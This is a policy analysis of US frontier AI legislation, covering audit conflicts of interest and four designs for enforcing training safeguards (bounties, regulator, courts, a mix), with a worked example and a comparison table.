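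In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and stop states from adding their own audit requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published a different outline on 19 November that would preserve stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

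Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, relaying Reuters and Politico, describes a federal bill that divides the tasks more clearly and echoes proposals from Anthropic. Developers could pay independent assessors, but the payment could not depend on the result. An assessor who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the evaluation. The department could then ask a judge to halt the model, but no agency could suspend the work on its own.

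### Shopping for a lenient checker

The main objection to private checkers is that developers will hire the ones most likely to approve them. At a debate on 1 December, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said his state was considering how to prevent this conflict of interest if it made audits mandatory (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that legislators first had to define what an audit would measure.

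Credit ratings show how serious the conflict can become. Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Bad forecasts of house prices explain some of these downgrades. But Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that in corporate bonds, as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well. Ball and Hadfield expect competition among checkers to improve the quality of checking, but it can therefore have the opposite effect.

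Hadfield replies that a private regulator loses its entire market share if the government finds that it has failed. This has happened in financial auditing, where Arthur Andersen collected $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000 while approving misleading accounts. The scandal destroyed Andersen within two years, leaving only four large accounting firms. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors accepted $456 million instead of putting the firm on trial, and many observers thought they were afraid of leaving only three.

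The threat to a checker also depends on how many clients it has. Suppose each of its n clients pays the same fee. If it fails one client and that client leaves, it loses 1/n of its income, but if it loses its licence, it loses everything. Passing a client that ought to fail is therefore profitable when the chance of losing the licence is less than

1 ÷ n.

A 2% chance of being caught is enough to deter a checker with 50 clients from auditing leniently. A checker whose only clients are two frontier developers would need to face a 50% chance, and few regulators catch half of all lenient audits.

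A better answer comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

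California's ban on fees that depend on the result copies only a small part of this, because a developer can still decline to rehire a strict auditor. A state could collect the fees and assign each developer an auditor from a licensed list. Auditors would have less reason to invent cheaper or better tests, which would not win them clients. This drawback is probably worth accepting for frontier AI, although it is far easier to remeasure smoke than to recheck a model's safety.

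### One violation under four designs

Even a strict auditor visits only occasionally, while employees are at work every day. Suppose a law requires developers to keep models off the internet during training and to record the models' actions in logs the models cannot alter. A company begins a 90-day training run without either precaution, and 200 of its employees know about it.

If employees have, on average, a 1% chance of informing, the earlier formula gives an 87% chance of a leak. That falls to 49% if half of such companies are too close-knit for anyone to inform. This example assumes that an employee has proof by day 10 and is willing to hand it over. All the figures are invented, but they make the designs easier to compare.

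If enforcement relies on a bounty alone, the employee files a case or sells the proof to a hunter. A single fine for the whole run gives the company no reason to stop, because it has already committed the offence. A daily fine does, but a hunter who receives a share of it earns more by waiting. An insurer could press the company to stop, but only if one had agreed to cover it. The run may well finish before anyone proves the case. A falsely accused company has to pay its lawyers, and it recovers the money only if the hunter is liable for those costs and can pay them.

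**A regulator alone.** Suppose the regulator can order a halt, though no American frontier AI law in force gives it that power. If its staff take two weeks to check the proof, training stops on day 24. But without a reward, employees are less likely to come forward, and officials can ignore those who do. A false accusation does the company little harm if officials drop it after a few questions, but officials who dislike the company can keep investigating it or order a halt on weak evidence.

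If only courts enforced the law, the employee would have to find someone who can sue, which may be impossible in a federal court because the model has not hurt anybody. If a state court accepts the case, the plaintiff's lawyers might file on day 24. Anthropic got a temporary order against the Defense Department in the same month it sued, while Florida's motion against OpenAI was still pending after about seven weeks. If the judge took four to seven weeks, training would stop between day 52 and day 73. A falsely accused company would pay legal fees and perhaps lose weeks of training. A competitor could secretly pay for the suit, and plaintiffs would look for a sympathetic judge.

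In a mixed system, the employee takes the proof to the regulator in return for a fixed reward, so waiting does not increase the payment. The regulator then has 14 days to go to court. If it does nothing, the employee can sue in the government's name, which also avoids the problem of standing. A judge who finds that either precaution is missing must stop the training until the company adds it, but can choose any fine up to a high maximum.

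If the regulator files on day 24 and the judge needs a week to decide two factual questions, training stops on day 31. If the regulator does nothing, the judge may need two weeks, because no official has examined the evidence, and training stops on day 38. The waiting period has to be short, because a 60-day wait like the False Claims Act's would delay the order until day 84.

The right to sue also brings more innocent companies to court. Suppose the regulator acts on 50% of true reports and 5% of false ones, and employees sue over 60% of the remaining true reports and 20% of the remaining false ones. The share of true reports that reach a court rises from 50% to 80%, but the share of false ones rises from 5% to 24%. If a judge privately reviewed the evidence first and rejected half of the false suits, the share of false reports that reach a court would fall to 14.5%. The review might delay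 an order by a few days.

In the table, E marks entries based mainly on experiments, court rulings or the record of similar laws, and R marks those based on reasoning. Every entry about speed or the harm from a false accusation is marked R because nobody has yet used any of these designs to stop a training run.

| | Bounty alone | Regulator alone | Courts alone | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices | Employees who want the bounty (E) | Inspectors and unpaid informants (E) | Victims, or the recipient of a leak (R) | Employees who want the reward (E) |
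| Who brings the case | A hunter, even over a trivial breach (E) | The regulator, if it chooses (E) | Someone with standing, or nobody (E) | The regulator, or the employee after 14 days (R) |
| When training stops | Perhaps not before day 90 (R) | Day 24, or never (R) | Day 52 to 73, or never (R) | Day 31 to 38 (R) |
| Cost of a false accusation | Legal fees (R) | Staff time, or a wrongful halt (R) | Legal fees and perhaps weeks of training (R) | Staff time; legal fees and a short halt if it reaches court (R) |
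| Who could abuse the power | Hunters, by taking bribes or framing people (E) | Officials, by protecting or punishing a company (E) | Plaintiffs, by choosing their judge (E) | Officials, by filing a weak case; employees, by faking proof (R) |

The regulator alone is a week faster than the mix if it wants to act, but the mix is safer if there is a substantial chance that the regulator won't. The mix is weakest on day 13, when a regulator that wanted to protect the company could file a feeble case just to keep the employee out of court. The statute could copy the test in Proposition 65 and block the private suit only while the regulator is diligently prosecuting its own case. It could also let the employee's lawyer show the judge any evidence that the regulator left out.
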